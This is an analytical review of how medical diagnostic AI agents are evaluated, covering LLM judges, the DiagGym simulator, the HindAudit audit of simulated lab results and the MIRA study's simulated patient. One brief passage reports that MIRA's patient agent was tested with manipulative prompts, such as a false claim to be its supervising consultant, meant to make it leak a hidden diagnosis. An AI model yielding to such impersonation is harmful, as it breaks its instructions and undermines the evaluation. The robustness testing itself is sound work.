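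A stricter prompt might have helped. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of LLM judges, describes an automated examiner that graded leniently until it was instructed to mark more strictly. But the review also reports that LLM judges are unreliable at detecting invented facts in clinical summaries, a fairly similar task. Giving GPT-4o the same instructions and the same 100 instances as the physicians would show how much of the gap remains.

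Qiu and colleagues validated GPT-4o against physicians on other tasks. A panel of 12 senior physicians checked its decisions on whether a diagnosis was correct, whether an agent had met a written criterion and whether a test was on a reference list. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 96% to 100% of the time. Two of these tasks mostly require recognizing that two names mean the same thing, so success at them is weak evidence that a judge can spot an implausible patient in a chain of 40 results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends validating an LLM judge against physicians separately for each criterion, and the DiagGym figures are a good reason to do so.

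LLM judges can be more lenient or stricter than clinicians, so auditors can't correct for bias by always lowering the scores. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician, and GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once. But the judge in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scored clinical safety almost a point lower than clinicians did. The direction can also change within one model. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), GPT-5 was the most generous of three leading models used as judges on one set of cases, but 15 points below the physicians on another.

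GPT-4o may catch a different share of bad chains (those the physicians would fail) from each simulator, so a correction worked out on one may not fit another. Suppose both sets of failure rates applied to the same chains, and the physicians would have failed every chain that GPT-4o failed. GPT-4o would then have caught 39% of the bad chains from MedGemma-27B, 24% from DeepSeek-v3 and 14% from Qwen2.5-72B. If it also failed some chains that the physicians would have passed, it caught even fewer bad ones. The figure for DiagGym is 62%, but it could easily be far off because the physicians failed only five of its chains.

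GPT-4o ranked DiagGym above Qwen2.5-72B, as the physicians did, but it put the gap at less than five points and they put it at 51. A pass rate of 92% could mislead readers into thinking that a simulator is nearly free of errors. To check, physicians can read a small random sample of the chains that GPT-4o passed, separately for each simulator. If they read 50 and find nothing wrong, the failure rate among passed chains is probably below 6%.

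SDBench's gatekeeper is also a prompted model that receives the diagnosis, so it may make errors similar to those the physicians found. The failure rates can't be applied to it directly, because it runs on a different model. Qiu and colleagues tested only open models as simulators, since closed ones were too slow and expensive for the training they planned.

### DiagAgent, trained and tested in DiagGym

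DiagGym supplies test results for training DiagAgent, a diagnostic agent that learns by trial and error. This training requires many results, and DiagGym can generate one in about half a second on a single graphics processor, while DeepSeek-v3 requires at least 16. DiagAgent orders tests, receives generated results and eventually makes a diagnosis. Its reward depends on whether the diagnosis is right, how well the tests it ordered match a reference list from the real record, and whether it finishes within 12 turns.

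Qiu and colleagues scored DiagAgent on DiagBench, a benchmark whose main part is 750 physician-reviewed MIMIC-IV cases. In the end-to-end test, the agent starts with the patient's complaint and history and orders tests from DiagGym until it is ready to diagnose. The largest version of DiagAgent was right in 62.7% of cases. The best of the other agents, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 51.5%.

The single-turn test uses real results and no simulator. The agent receives the history and the results of a series of tests from the patient's record, and has to name the diagnosis at once. DiagAgent scored 87.9%.

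The simulator doesn't explain the whole 25-point difference, because the end-to-end test is also a harder task. In the single-turn test, the agent doesn't choose which tests to order or when to stop. DeepSeek-v3 had already reviewed each record, knowing the diagnosis, and kept the tests most informative about it. In the end-to-end test, an agent can fail to order the decisive scan or stop too early, and it would then do badly even if every result it received were real.

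Agents that never trained in DiagGym also scored 22 to 46 points lower in the end-to-end test than in the single-turn test. Baichuan-M1, a medical language model, had the largest drop. Its single-turn score of 78.9% was second only to DiagAgent's, but it scored 33.3% end to end. It averaged 2.3 turns per case in that test, compared with 6.7 for DiagAgent, so it probably gave its diagnosis before it had enough evidence.

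Researchers could isolate the simulator's effect by using DiagGym to generate results for exactly the tests that the single-turn version supplies, then asking the agent for a diagnosis from those results. Any difference from 87.9% would come from the generated results. Qiu and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Using one simulator for both training and testing may also have favored DiagAgent over its competitors. Suppose DiagGym reports low sodium in nearly every patient with some disease, when only half of real patients with that disease have low sodium. DiagAgent could learn to rely on low sodium to diagnose the disease, and would then score higher on the end-to-end test for doing so. The other agents had not trained in DiagGym, so they had no chance to learn such patterns from it.

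DiagAgent also led on real results, by nine points over Baichuan-M1, so some of what it learned works outside the simulator. But those results come from the same hospital database as its training data. On 1,507 cases from three other sources, its single-turn lead shrank to less than two points. Its end-to-end lead over Claude Sonnet 4 shrank from 11 points to under four. DiagGym generated the test results for those cases too, so even this smaller lead may depend partly on DiagAgent's training in the simulator.

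## HindAudit: how much diagnostic information simulated results carry

A gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis might write synthetic findings that point to it too clearly. HindAudit, published by Zhu and colleagues in November 2026, tests simulated laboratory results for this problem. The simulated results carried less information about the diagnosis than real ones, and prompted gatekeepers lost far more of that information than DiagGym did. But in a small group of cases, an agent scored higher with a gatekeeper's results than with the patients' real ones.

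### Recovering the diagnosis from laboratory values

The audit uses MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied DiagGym's training records. Zhu and colleagues selected 27,489 emergency admissions, one per patient, and sorted them into 50 common diagnostic categories. They left out injuries, mental disorders and patients who arrived with a known diagnosis. Acute pulmonary embolism is one of the 50 categories, so the cases could have included a patient like the invented woman.

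They then trained classifiers on the real results of about 22,000 of these patients. A classifier uses a patient's laboratory values to assign a probability to each of the 50 categories. Suppose it gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.30 from the woman's real results and 0.12 from simulated ones. The simulated results then contain less evidence of the embolism, or at least less that this classifier can use.

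The classifiers, which Zhu and colleagues call judges, are small statistical models, not LLMs. The linear classifier adds up weighted evidence from the 300 most common laboratory items. The boosted classifier combines many small decision trees, so it can also use thresholds and combinations of values. Neither was trained on simulated results, so neither could learn to treat a simulator's quirks, such as the same potassium level for every patient with kidney failure, as evidence.

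The idea is older than diagnostic agents. *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) calls it "Train on Real, Test on Synthetic" and notes that a generator can still score well if it keeps producing the same few patients. If every simulated patient with an embolism had the same textbook results, a classifier would recognize them all. A high score therefore shows that the results point to the right disease, but the spread of values needs a separate check, like the one in the DiagGym evaluation.

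For the simulator analyses, Zhu and colleagues used 460 test cases, about ten per category. They had each simulator generate every result five times and averaged the classifier's probabilities.

### Three versions of the patient's file

Each simulator worked from up to three versions of the file. The fullest version, which is roughly what DiagGym receives, contained the final diagnosis and the patient's history from the discharge summary. A history-only version left out the diagnosis. A complaint-only version gave only the patient's sex and main complaint, so for the invented woman it would contain little more than "female, shortness of breath".

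Comparing the full file with the history-only version isolates the effect of stating the diagnosis, but a simulator without the diagnosis could often infer it from the history. Doctors wrote these histories at discharge, when they knew the diagnosis, and 52% of the histories mention a word from it. A simple text classifier identified the right category from the history alone in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a classifier that used all the real examination results.

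The complaint-only version does hide the diagnosis, but it would make ordering tests pointless. In the audit's experiments with agents, the agent also starts with the patient's sex and complaint, so results generated from those two facts alone add no information about the disease. Real test results depend on the patient's disease, so a simulator can imitate them only if its input includes the disease or enough history to suggest it.

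Zhu and colleagues recommend giving simulators only information available when the patient arrived, where possible. That seems right for the text the agent reads, but applying it to test results would remove much of what makes a test useful. A simulator that knows the diagnosis is a problem only if its results are more revealing than real ones, or revealing in a different way.

### The registered tests

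Before each run, Zhu and colleagues recorded the hypothesis, the main measure and the rule for success in a timestamped protocol. Five of these registered tests concerned the simulator, and none met its rule for success.

| Question | Simulator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the full file, are simulated results more revealing than real ones? | World model (3B) | No: the classifier's accuracy was 8.0 points lower |
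| Does adding the diagnosis to the history make results more revealing? | Gatekeeper (14B) | 0.7 points (95% interval −0.4 to 1.7); the rule required at least 2 |
| With the full file, are results more revealing than both real ones and complaint-only ones? | Gatekeeper (14B) | Probability of the true category 0.143 lower than for real results, 0.017 higher than for complaint-only |
| Does an agent diagnose better when the gatekeeper has the full file than when it has only the complaint? | Gatekeeper (14B) | No difference (−1.5 to 1.5 points) |
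| With the full file, are results from a larger gatekeeper more revealing than real ones? | Gatekeeper (32B) | No: probability 0.117 lower |

The labels 3B, 14B and 32B give the models' size in billions of parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained the 3B world model themselves on the same kind of records as DiagGym.

The researchers designed each round of tests after the previous one had failed. They had declared the third test in the table the last one for this hypothesis, but then tried again with a larger gatekeeper. Repeated attempts can eventually produce a false positive, but every attempt here failed, so the extra ones don't weaken the conclusion.

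Five simulators ran both with and without the diagnosis. Stating it raised the classifier's accuracy most for the 3B world model, by 1.4 points (interval 0.3 to 2.4), and had no measurable effect for the gatekeepers.

Deleting the diagnosis from a gatekeeper's file but leaving the history in place should therefore change its laboratory results little. Knowledge of the disease still has some influence on them. Every simulator tested with both files produced more revealing results from the full file than from the complaint alone, by 0.014 to 0.059 in the probability of the true category. The difference was largest for DiagGym. The classifiers were sensitive enough to detect these small differences, so they would probably have detected a large effect of the diagnosis too.

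### Calculating signal retention

Signal retention is the share of the diagnostic information in real results that survives in simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues calculate it as

(*p*(simulated) − *c*) / (*p*(real) − *c*),

where *p* is the average probability that the classifier gives to the true category and *c* is chance. With 50 categories, *c* is 1/50, or 0.02.

In one group of 175 cases, the linear classifier gave the true category an average probability of 0.264 from the real results and 0.110 from those of a 32B gatekeeper. The signal retention is

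(0.110 − 0.02) / (0.264 − 0.02) = 0.090 / 0.244 = 0.37.

The gatekeeper's results kept 37% of the signal. This is the ratio of 0.110 to 0.264 after subtracting from each the 0.02 that a classifier would get by guessing. Without the subtraction, the ratio would be 42%.

A simulator can score 1 without reproducing each patient's values. If it drew new results for each patient with the right probabilities, some patients would get more revealing results than their real ones and others would get less revealing ones, but the average over many patients would be the same. The score therefore suits synthetic findings, which have no true value to match.

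The measure may slightly overstate how much diagnostic information the simulated values carry. The classifiers also use which of the 300 items are missing from a patient's results, and doctors choose tests partly based on what they suspect. If a simulated patient has the same list of tests as the real one, the list itself carries some information about the diagnosis, so part of the retained signal would come from the doctors' choices and not from the simulated values.

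### Gatekeepers and world models

The table shows signal retention when the simulators had the full file and generated each result without access to the patient's other results.

| Simulator | Type | Linear classifier | Boosted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gatekeeper | 16% | 43% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | Gatekeeper | 20% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Gatekeeper | 27% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Gatekeeper | 32% | 58% |
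| DiagGym (7B) | World model | 72% | 76% |

DiagGym kept the most signal with both classifiers, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the classifier. With the linear classifier, it kept more than twice as much signal as the best gatekeeper. With the boosted classifier, it led the 72B gatekeeper by only 14 percentage points, and their 95% intervals overlap (67–85% for DiagGym and 53–72% for the gatekeeper).

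The difference probably arises because the simulated results carry the information in a form that a weighted sum handles badly. An exaggerated value, for instance, can throw off a weighted sum, while a decision tree only checks whether the value is above some threshold. A less likely explanation is that the boosted classifier also receives the "abnormal" flags that gatekeepers attach to their results. The linear classifier in the table doesn't receive them, because DiagGym never writes such flags. But when Zhu and colleagues gave it the flags in a check on about two thirds of the cases, the 14B and 32B gatekeepers still kept only 6–19% of the signal.

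Larger gatekeepers did better up to a point. The 32B model kept more signal than the 14B model from the same family, but prompts from the 32B model onward also named the usual unit for each test. Without this help, the 14B model used the hospital's own unit less than half the time. That usually made no difference to the number, but a normal glucose level is about 90 in mg/dL and about 5 in mmol/L. A classifier trained on the hospital's records could therefore mistake a healthy patient's glucose result for a dangerously low one. The 72B model, whose prompt also named the units, kept no more signal than the 32B model when measured with the linear classifier, and only slightly more with the boosted one.

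Training seems to matter more than size. In a second set of runs, the simulators received the patient's real earlier results before generating each new one. The 3B world model kept 84% of the signal with the linear classifier and 81% with the boosted one, and DiagGym kept 77% and 82%. The 14B gatekeeper kept 25% and 46%.

The comparison favors the world models in one respect. They learned from the same hospital's records as the classifiers, so they could pick up local patterns, such as how ill its heart failure patients usually are. A gatekeeper could lose signal just because its results fit patients at another hospital. That mismatch would matter little in SDBench, whose cases come from elsewhere, so a gatekeeper there could be better than these percentages suggest.

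DiagGym's training list is unpublished, so the model might also have memorized some of the test cases. To check, Zhu and colleagues ran it on 225 cases that Qiu and colleagues had kept out of its training. On these cases, it retained 70% of the signal with the linear classifier and 75% with the boosted one. These figures are almost the same as before, so memorization probably doesn't explain the earlier results.

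### Typicalization

Patients often lack a sign that their disease usually causes. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, usually makes the white cell count abnormal. *Monocyte distribution width enhances early sepsis detection in the emergency department* (Crouser, Parrillo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 31% of 385 emergency patients with sepsis had a normal count on arrival.

Suppose one of those patients had a real white cell count of 8,000 per microliter, in the middle of the normal range, and a simulator given the sepsis diagnosis reports 18,000. Zhu and colleagues call this replacement of an atypical result with a typical one typicalization. They count a normal result as atypical if at least 60% of patients in the same diagnostic category have an abnormal one. A normal white cell count in sepsis would qualify, since 69% of sepsis patients have an abnormal count. They also count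 an abnormal result as atypical if at most 20% of patients in the category have one, but the rates they report are only for atypically normal results.

The 32B gatekeeper turned 61% of those results abnormal when it had the full file, and 39% when it had only the sex and complaint. The 72B gatekeeper and Phi-4 reached about the same rate with the full file. Zhu and colleagues also tested these two models with the history-only version, and removing the diagnosis lowered the rate by only two or three percentage points. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for DiagGym because it doesn't flag results as abnormal.

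A good simulator could also have a typicalization rate near 61%. Suppose a simulator gives septic patients abnormal white counts exactly as often as real ones have them, 69% of the time. If nothing in the file indicates which patients have normal counts, it will report an abnormal count for 69% of the patients whose real count was normal. The audit counts a patient as atypically normal only on tests that are abnormal in at least 60% of patients with that diagnosis, so random results that match the real frequencies would produce a typicalization rate of about 60%.

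Whether the gatekeeper exaggerates depends on what it does with the typical patients. Suppose it also keeps 95% of the abnormal white counts abnormal. The share of septic patients with an abnormal count would then be

0.69 × 0.95 + 0.31 × 0.61 = 0.84,

well above the real 69%, and sepsis would be easier to recognize in the simulation than in the hospital. If it keeps only 70% of them abnormal, the share is 67%, and there is no exaggeration at all, just different patients with the abnormal counts. Zhu and colleagues don't report this second rate.

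Physicians also noticed overly severe findings in DeepSeek-v3's simulated patients, which is further evidence that prompted models exaggerate. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports a similar problem in psychiatry, where simulated patients endorse nearly every symptom on most questionnaires, while real people with the same total score have only some of the symptoms.

Developers still give simulators the diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) trains an agent with a simulator that reuses recorded test results where it can. When it has no recorded result, the simulator looks up how the true diagnosis is associated with test results and has a language model write one. If the language model always chose the most likely result, the agent would never see a septic patient with a normal white count. The agent would see such patients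 about as often as a doctor does if the language model followed the recorded probabilities.

### An agent that did better with simulated results

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulator changes an agent's diagnoses. The agent received the patient's sex and complaint and could order up to five laboratory panels, such as a blood count or liver tests. It then listed the five most likely of the 50 categories. The panel results came from either the real record or a gatekeeper.

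HindAudit's registered test used a 14B agent on 721 cases, but it was nearly useless for measuring how much diagnostic information simulated results carry, because the agent hardly used the results. It put the right category first in 20.7% of cases with real results and 19.6% with no laboratory results. An agent that ignores test results will score the same with any simulator. A stronger 32B agent gained only 1.9 points from real results.

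Many of the 50 diagnoses depend on a scan or a procedure, so blood and urine tests do little to identify them. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose eight categories of diagnosis that doctors usually make from these tests, including kidney failure, hepatitis and urinary infection. They fixed the list before looking at the agents' results by category. In the 175 cases in these categories, real results did help the 32B agent, by 4.0 points.

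In the 175 cases where the gatekeeper's results kept only 37% of the signal, the agent did better with the gatekeeper than with the patients' own results. Its five choices included the right category 8.0 percentage points more often when the gatekeeper had the full file (95% interval 2.3 to 13.7).

The 8.0-point difference is a net gain of only 14 patients out of 175. For the agent's first choice, the gain was 1.7 points, or three patients, which could easily be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and Zhu and colleagues made several such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons.

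If results with less diagnostic information do help, the reason could be that a classifier and an agent use different parts of the same results. In an invented example, half the patients have disease A and half have disease B, and doctors can order one main test and nine minor ones. The main test is abnormal in 70% of patients with A and 10% of patients with B. Each minor test is abnormal in 60% of patients with A and 40% of patients with B, independently of the others.

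A simulator typicalizes the main test, making it abnormal in 95% of patients with A, and leaves the rate in B at 10%. It lacks information about what the minor tests should show, so it makes each one abnormal half the time in both diseases. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses for an agent that uses only the main test and for a classifier trained on real patients to weigh all ten tests.

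| Source of results | Agent, main test only | Classifier, all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 80% | 83% |
| Simulator | 92.5% | 78% |

The exaggerated main test helps both the agent and the classifier. The minor tests have become noise, which doesn't affect the agent but hurts the classifier more than the main test helps it.

Zhu and colleagues hypothesize much the same explanation, that typicalization supplies the few decisive values an agent looks for. They ruled out the simpler explanation that the gatekeeper gave hints in its wording. Interpretive words such as "elevated" appeared in only 0.4% of its results, whether it had the full file or just the complaint.

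Another possible explanation is that the agent and the gatekeeper both ran on Qwen2.5-32B. The gatekeeper may write findings that the model associates with hepatitis, and the agent may then use the same associations to diagnose it. An agent built on a different model might gain less. Researchers could separate this effect from typicalization by running the same 175 cases with several combinations of agent and gatekeeper models. They could also give the agent the real results with only the atypical values replaced by typical ones, and measure how much of the 8.0-point gain this reproduces.

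### A larger effect from the case description

As well as the simulator, Zhu and colleagues examined the case description that an agent reads at the start, which benchmark builders often have a language model write from the discharge summary. Four language models that received such a description and no test results named the right category in 39.7% of cases. When they received the information recorded in triage and the patient's earlier medical history instead, the figure was 25.4%.

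Removing the names of diagnoses from both texts left the gap unchanged. A description without the word "bleeding" can still mention black, tarry stools. In a registered replication on other patients from the same hospital, the gap was 11.1 points.

Some of those details might have come up in conversation with the patient on arrival. MIMIC-IV has no notes from that conversation, so the gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight and probably an overestimate. Even so, it is a reason not to blame the simulator for every inflated score. Six interactive agents that ordered tests and received only real results scored 7.2 points higher on average with the benchmark-style description, though their ranking hardly changed.

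### Imaging, biopsies and stronger models

The simulator results apply to laboratory values from one American hospital. Scans, biopsies and endoscopies produce written reports, in which a simulator given the diagnosis can reveal it in many more ways. For example, HindAudit's classifiers couldn't have assessed the synthetic biopsy report or leg X-rays in SDBench's Erdheim-Chester encounter.

All the simulators were open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues kept the records on a local server to protect them, so they couldn't test o4-mini, the model behind the original SDBench gatekeeper. Nori and colleagues also gave that gatekeeper the whole published case, including the recorded test results, while the gatekeepers in HindAudit had the history and diagnosis. Access to real results should make it easier to invent others that fit the case.

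*EHRWorld* provides some evidence about stronger prompted models. It compared GPT-5.2 with small world models trained on MIMIC-IV. Over whole simulated hospital stays, 67% of GPT-5.2's numerical results were within 25% of the real value, compared with 72% for the best trained model. The trained model led by much more on cultures and similar tests, where it scored 0.91 out of 1 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.55.

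The small gap on numerical results suggests that a frontier gatekeeper might keep more diagnostic information than the open models in HindAudit. But being within 25% of the real value is a weak test for some measurements. A sodium level of 140 is normal and 120 is an emergency, yet they differ by less than 17%. *EHRWorld* also scored whether each value was correctly normal or abnormal, and GPT-5.2 got 0.63 to the trained model's 0.67. Even that score treats each value separately, whereas a diagnosis often depends on several together.

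## The MIRA study: rewording questions and checking answers against the patient's history

The MIRA study avoided invented test results by giving its diagnostic agent, MIRA, only real ones and simulating only the patient's side of the conversation. The researchers checked the simulated patient's answers and found very few contradictions and no leaked diagnoses. But they counted an answer as faithful if nothing in the patient's recorded history contradicted it, so the check could not detect most invented answers.

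### Real tests and a simulated patient

A team led by Jakob Kather at TU Dresden developed MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action). *Nature* published the study, *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather, 2026), in June. MIRA works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it questions the patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and admits the patient with a diagnosis. It has eleven tools and over 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

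The 574 cases are real emergency admissions from MIMIC-IV, the database also used for DiagGym and HindAudit. They cover eight diagnoses: appendicitis (148 cases), inflamed gallbladder (129), pulmonary embolism (90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) and pancreatic cancer (23).

MIRA found the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of the cases, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Two groups of physicians also worked through 311 of the cases, questioning the same patient agent and using the same tools through a graphical interface. On these cases, MIRA scored 87.8% and four board-certified physicians scored 78.1%. A group of four residents and two specialists scored 71.1%, or 71.7% by the study's own paired counts.

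### What "N/A" prevents

When MIRA or a physician orders a test, the simulator returns the earliest result in the patient's record. If the hospital never did the test, it returns "N/A" or a message that the examination could not be performed. In one printed example, MIRA orders a long list of blood values and gets most of them, but albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer come back as N/A.

This method, replay, removes most of the errors that auditors found in generated results. No test result can conflict with the record, change between runs, or be more typical of the disease than the patient's real result. The invented woman with the pulmonary embolism would have a D-dimer of 2,300 every time, and no agent would be shown a clot behind her knee.

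A referee for *Nature* objected that answering N/A was unrealistic. Kather and his team replied that a program inventing plausible results would have to account for drug effects and coexisting diseases, and that its results would be extremely hard to check. They gave the example of a patient on 26 drugs, for whom even small inaccuracies could spread through the agent's later decisions. They also argued that doctors sometimes have to work without results too, such as when a laboratory machine is down or no ultrasound is available.

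The comparison with a broken machine is only partly right, because an N/A gives a hint about the patient's illness and a breakdown doesn't. SDBench abandoned "Not Available" because of such hints. In the printed example, the N/A for D-dimer suggests that the treating doctors weren't looking for a blood clot.

Replay also works only if the record contains the decisive test. Kather and his team had physicians review 600 candidate cases, and they dropped 26 because crucial evidence was missing. For example, some pneumonia patients had their chest X-rays at another hospital, so neither MIRA nor a physician could have confirmed the diagnosis. Dropping these cases was reasonable, but it means the remaining ones nearly always include the usual tests for the disease.

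The board-certified physicians probably had scan requests refused with N/A more often than MIRA did. In the median case, MIRA ordered no unrecorded scans, while the physicians apparently ordered about one unrecorded scan for every recorded one. MIRA ordered slightly more unrecorded blood tests than the physicians did.

### The patient agent's instructions

The patient agent receives the patient's main symptom, a list of the drugs taken at home, and the history of present illness, which is the part of the doctor's notes that describes how the illness began and developed. The agent must speak as a layperson would, answer open questions in one to three sentences, and add nothing to the information it receives.

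The patient agent's instructions for gaps in the history are the opposite of the rule for tests. A diagnostic agent that orders a leg scan gets N/A if the record doesn't contain one, but the patient agent must deny having leg swelling if the history doesn't mention it. The patient agent may say that it doesn't know only for certain details, such as the dose of a drug.

Doctors write down some of the symptoms a patient denies, but they can't list every symptom the patient doesn't have. If the woman's history doesn't mention her legs, they may have looked normal, nobody may have asked about them, or she may have mentioned a sore calf and the doctor forgot to write it down. The patient agent gives the same firm "no" in all three cases.

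### Asking again in other words

In the second round of peer review, a referee asked for evidence that the patient agent gave consistent and accurate answers to differently worded questions. Kather and his team took 622 questions from the study's conversations and instructed a language model to change as many words as it could while keeping the exact medical meaning. For example, "Have you had any swelling in your legs?" might become "Did you notice either leg getting puffy?"

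They then gave a fresh copy of the patient agent the same conversation up to that point, followed by the reworded question. A physician compared the new answer with the original and decided whether a single patient could have given both. The physician also compared each answer with the history of present illness. An LLM judge made the same comparisons independently.

The table gives the physician's ratings. "Faithful" refers to the original answers, and its denominator excludes those the physician considered impossible to evaluate.

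| Who asked the questions | Pairs | Consistent pairs | Faithful answers | Not evaluable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA | 300 | 299 | 297 of 298 | 2 (0.7%) |
| Mixed-seniority physicians | 215 | 213 | 183 of 185 | 30 (14.0%) |
| Board-certified physicians | 107 | 106 | 103 of 104 | 3 (2.8%) |
| All | 622 | 618 (99.4%) | 583 of 587 (99.3%) | 35 (5.6%) |

The LLM judge was slightly stricter, rating 615 of the 622 pairs as consistent and 576 of 585 original answers as faithful. Answers to the reworded questions were about as faithful as the original answers, and the physician rated 583 of 588 as faithful.

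Four of the 622 pairs were inconsistent, a rate of 0.6% (exact 95% confidence interval 0.2% to 1.6%), so contradictions between runs were rare, at least for questions like these. The new wording may not have caused the four failures, since a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run. The researchers could have separated the two causes by also repeating some questions word for word.

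However, the standard for consistency was lenient. The LLM judge's instructions count two answers as consistent if both could be true of the same patient, even if one is less complete or adds new symptoms or history. If the invented woman names both of her medicines in one run and only the blood-pressure pill in the other, the pair passes, although an agent in the second run wouldn't learn about the estrogen. The pair also passes if she says in one run that she has nothing else to mention and in the other that her mother once had a clot.

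The patient agent's instructions also make it easy for it to answer consistently. If the agent has to deny every symptom that the history leaves out, and the history doesn't mention leg swelling, it will deny swelling however the question is worded. Its two answers would agree even if the real patient's leg had been swollen.

### Faithful unless contradicted

Checking answers against the patient's history looks like a stronger test because it uses a source outside the simulator. It can catch findings that contradict the history, but only four of the 587 original answers did so (0.7%, interval 0.2% to 1.7%).

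However, the instructions also tell the LLM judge to pass any answer that denies something the history doesn't mention. Claims of normal health, such as being able to exercise as usual, pass unless the history describes a limitation. The instructions don't clearly cover invented symptoms. An answer fails only if it contradicts an explicit statement in the history. The clot in the mother's leg contradicts nothing there, so a judge that followed the instructions closely would pass it.

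The 99.3% is the share of answers that the history didn't contradict, and an unknown number of those answers are unsupported findings. If 200 of the 587 answers concerned matters missing from the history, the history could hardly have contradicted them. All four contradictions would then come from the other 387 answers, giving an error rate of 1.0%, which is still low.

The 200 answers are the bigger problem. If the real patient had the symptom in 10% of those cases, 20 of the patient agent's denials would be false, five times the number of errors the physician found. Auditors can't recover the true figure from the records, but they could at least count the unsupported answers and report them separately. To do so, they would need to label each answer as supported, contradicted or unsupported instead of giving a single verdict on consistency.

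The study's medication results give some evidence about omissions. Only the patient agent received the list of drugs taken at home, so MIRA had to ask for it. MIRA documented 95.2% of the 1,319 listed drugs by name. After a physician excluded drugs that MIRA had started for the current illness, 99.6% of the home medicines MIRA documented were on the list. The patient agent must therefore have passed on nearly the whole list and rarely invented a drug that MIRA then recorded. This suggests that leaving out the estrogen would be unusual, at least when the diagnostic agent asks as thoroughly as MIRA does.

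The physicians wrote down far fewer drugs, often with a general instruction to continue the home medicines. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how completely the patient agent answered their questions.

### The 35 answers that nobody scored

Answers that the patient's history doesn't cover seem most likely to be in the "not evaluable" column. That would be worrying, because a patient agent has to make up its answers to these questions. The fidelity figure would then cover only the easier questions, and it would leave out far more of the answers in the mixed-seniority physicians' conversations (14.0%) than in MIRA's (0.7%). If every excluded answer were wrong, the error rate would be 15% for the physicians' conversations and 1% for MIRA's.

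The LLM judge's instructions rule this out, because they reserve the label for answers with no medical content, such as "Thank you" or a question back to the doctor. The judge must rate an answer with any medical information, including a denial of an unrecorded symptom, as consistent or inconsistent. Kather and his team don't give the physician's definition, but the physician and the LLM judge excluded almost the same number of answers (30 and 30 in the mixed-seniority group, three and three in the board-certified group, and two and four for MIRA), so they probably applied the same rule.

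The mixed-seniority physicians may have typed more remarks that weren't questions. The rewording instructions allow for messages as short as "okay", and a patient might only thank the physician for explaining the next test. Leaving such replies out is sensible and hardly changes the result, since counting all 35 as faithful would raise the rate from 99.3% to 99.4%.

The 583 successes therefore include the answers the patient agent had to make up. This is arguably worse than excluding them, because a reader who sees 14% of answers excluded at least knows something is missing.

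### A patient who tells the story too well

Another referee objected that the patient agent may act as a "perfect historian" and describe the illness more clearly than a real patient would, because it works from a history that a doctor organized afterward.

The rule about denying unrecorded symptoms probably makes this worse. Suppose the woman with the embolism also had heartburn, and her doctor left it out because it was unrelated to the clot. When asked, the patient agent would deny having heartburn, and the diagnostic agent would rule out a stomach problem sooner than it should. The concern has some empirical support, since Zhu and colleagues found that descriptions written with hindsight raised accuracy on cases from the same database.

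Kather and his team replied that there is no accepted measure of how coherent real emergency patients are, and that doctors shape the story by interrupting. They also split the patient's side of 80 conversations into 1,344 short utterances. A physician and a language model each labeled the ones that helped establish the diagnosis. These made up 22% to 43% of the total, depending on the disease, and were spread through the conversation.

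This shows that the patient agent doesn't recite the whole case at once. But the remaining utterances include thanks, acknowledgments and small talk, so patients may have mentioned only symptoms that fit the diagnosis.

The team also changed the patient agent's behavior in six ways and ran 80 cases with each. Some patients spoke only French or German, some were very anxious, and some insisted that they were healthy. MIRA's accuracy held steady. However, most of these changes affected how patients talked or what they believed about their illness, not the recorded symptoms, so they are a weak test of what would happen if the patient agent got the symptoms wrong.

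The published paper concedes part of the objection, acknowledging that the simulated answers may have been "more structured than real speech of patients in emergency departments", as The Decoder reports. It also acknowledges that GPT-4o and o1-preview, the language models behind MIRA, may have been trained on MIMIC-IV, which would make the measured accuracy an upper bound. The study's physicians all worked in emergency care in Germany, and emergency care is organized differently elsewhere.

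Outside experts raised similar concerns in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Midhun Parakkal Unni of the University of Sheffield named the simulated patient as one of the main limitations. Wei Xing, also at Sheffield, pointed out that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, which could explain some of its higher accuracy. Because of replay, the results of those extra tests were at least all real.

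### Leaks and earlier work-up

The history given to the patient agent can include events after the patient's arrival, such as what the emergency department did and found. The instructions tell the agent to ignore all of this and never reveal it. Whether the agent leaks the diagnosis therefore depends on how well a language model can withhold information in its own prompt.

Kather and his team manually reviewed all 933 conversations from the comparison with physicians, three for each of the 311 cases, and found no leaks of the diagnosis (interval 0% to 0.4%). A leak at any point in a conversation would have counted, so this result is easier to interpret than SDBench's zero leaks in 508 separate responses. The patient agent also never leaked the diagnosis in 880 responses to manipulative prompts, such as a false claim to be its supervising consultant.

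The reviewers separately counted conversations in which the patient disclosed earlier work-up, meaning tests or findings from before the visit to the emergency department. They found 31, or 3.3%. Of these, 14 came from only 63 conversations about pancreatic cancer, 11 from 135 about urinary tract infection, and six from 135 about pulmonary embolism. The other five diagnoses had none.

Many of the patients with pancreatic cancer came to the hospital because a scan elsewhere had already shown a mass, and some had had a biopsy, which explains the figure for that disease. A real patient would probably mention this, so the disclosure is realistic as well as faithful to the record. But it can still make the diagnosis almost as easy as a leak would.

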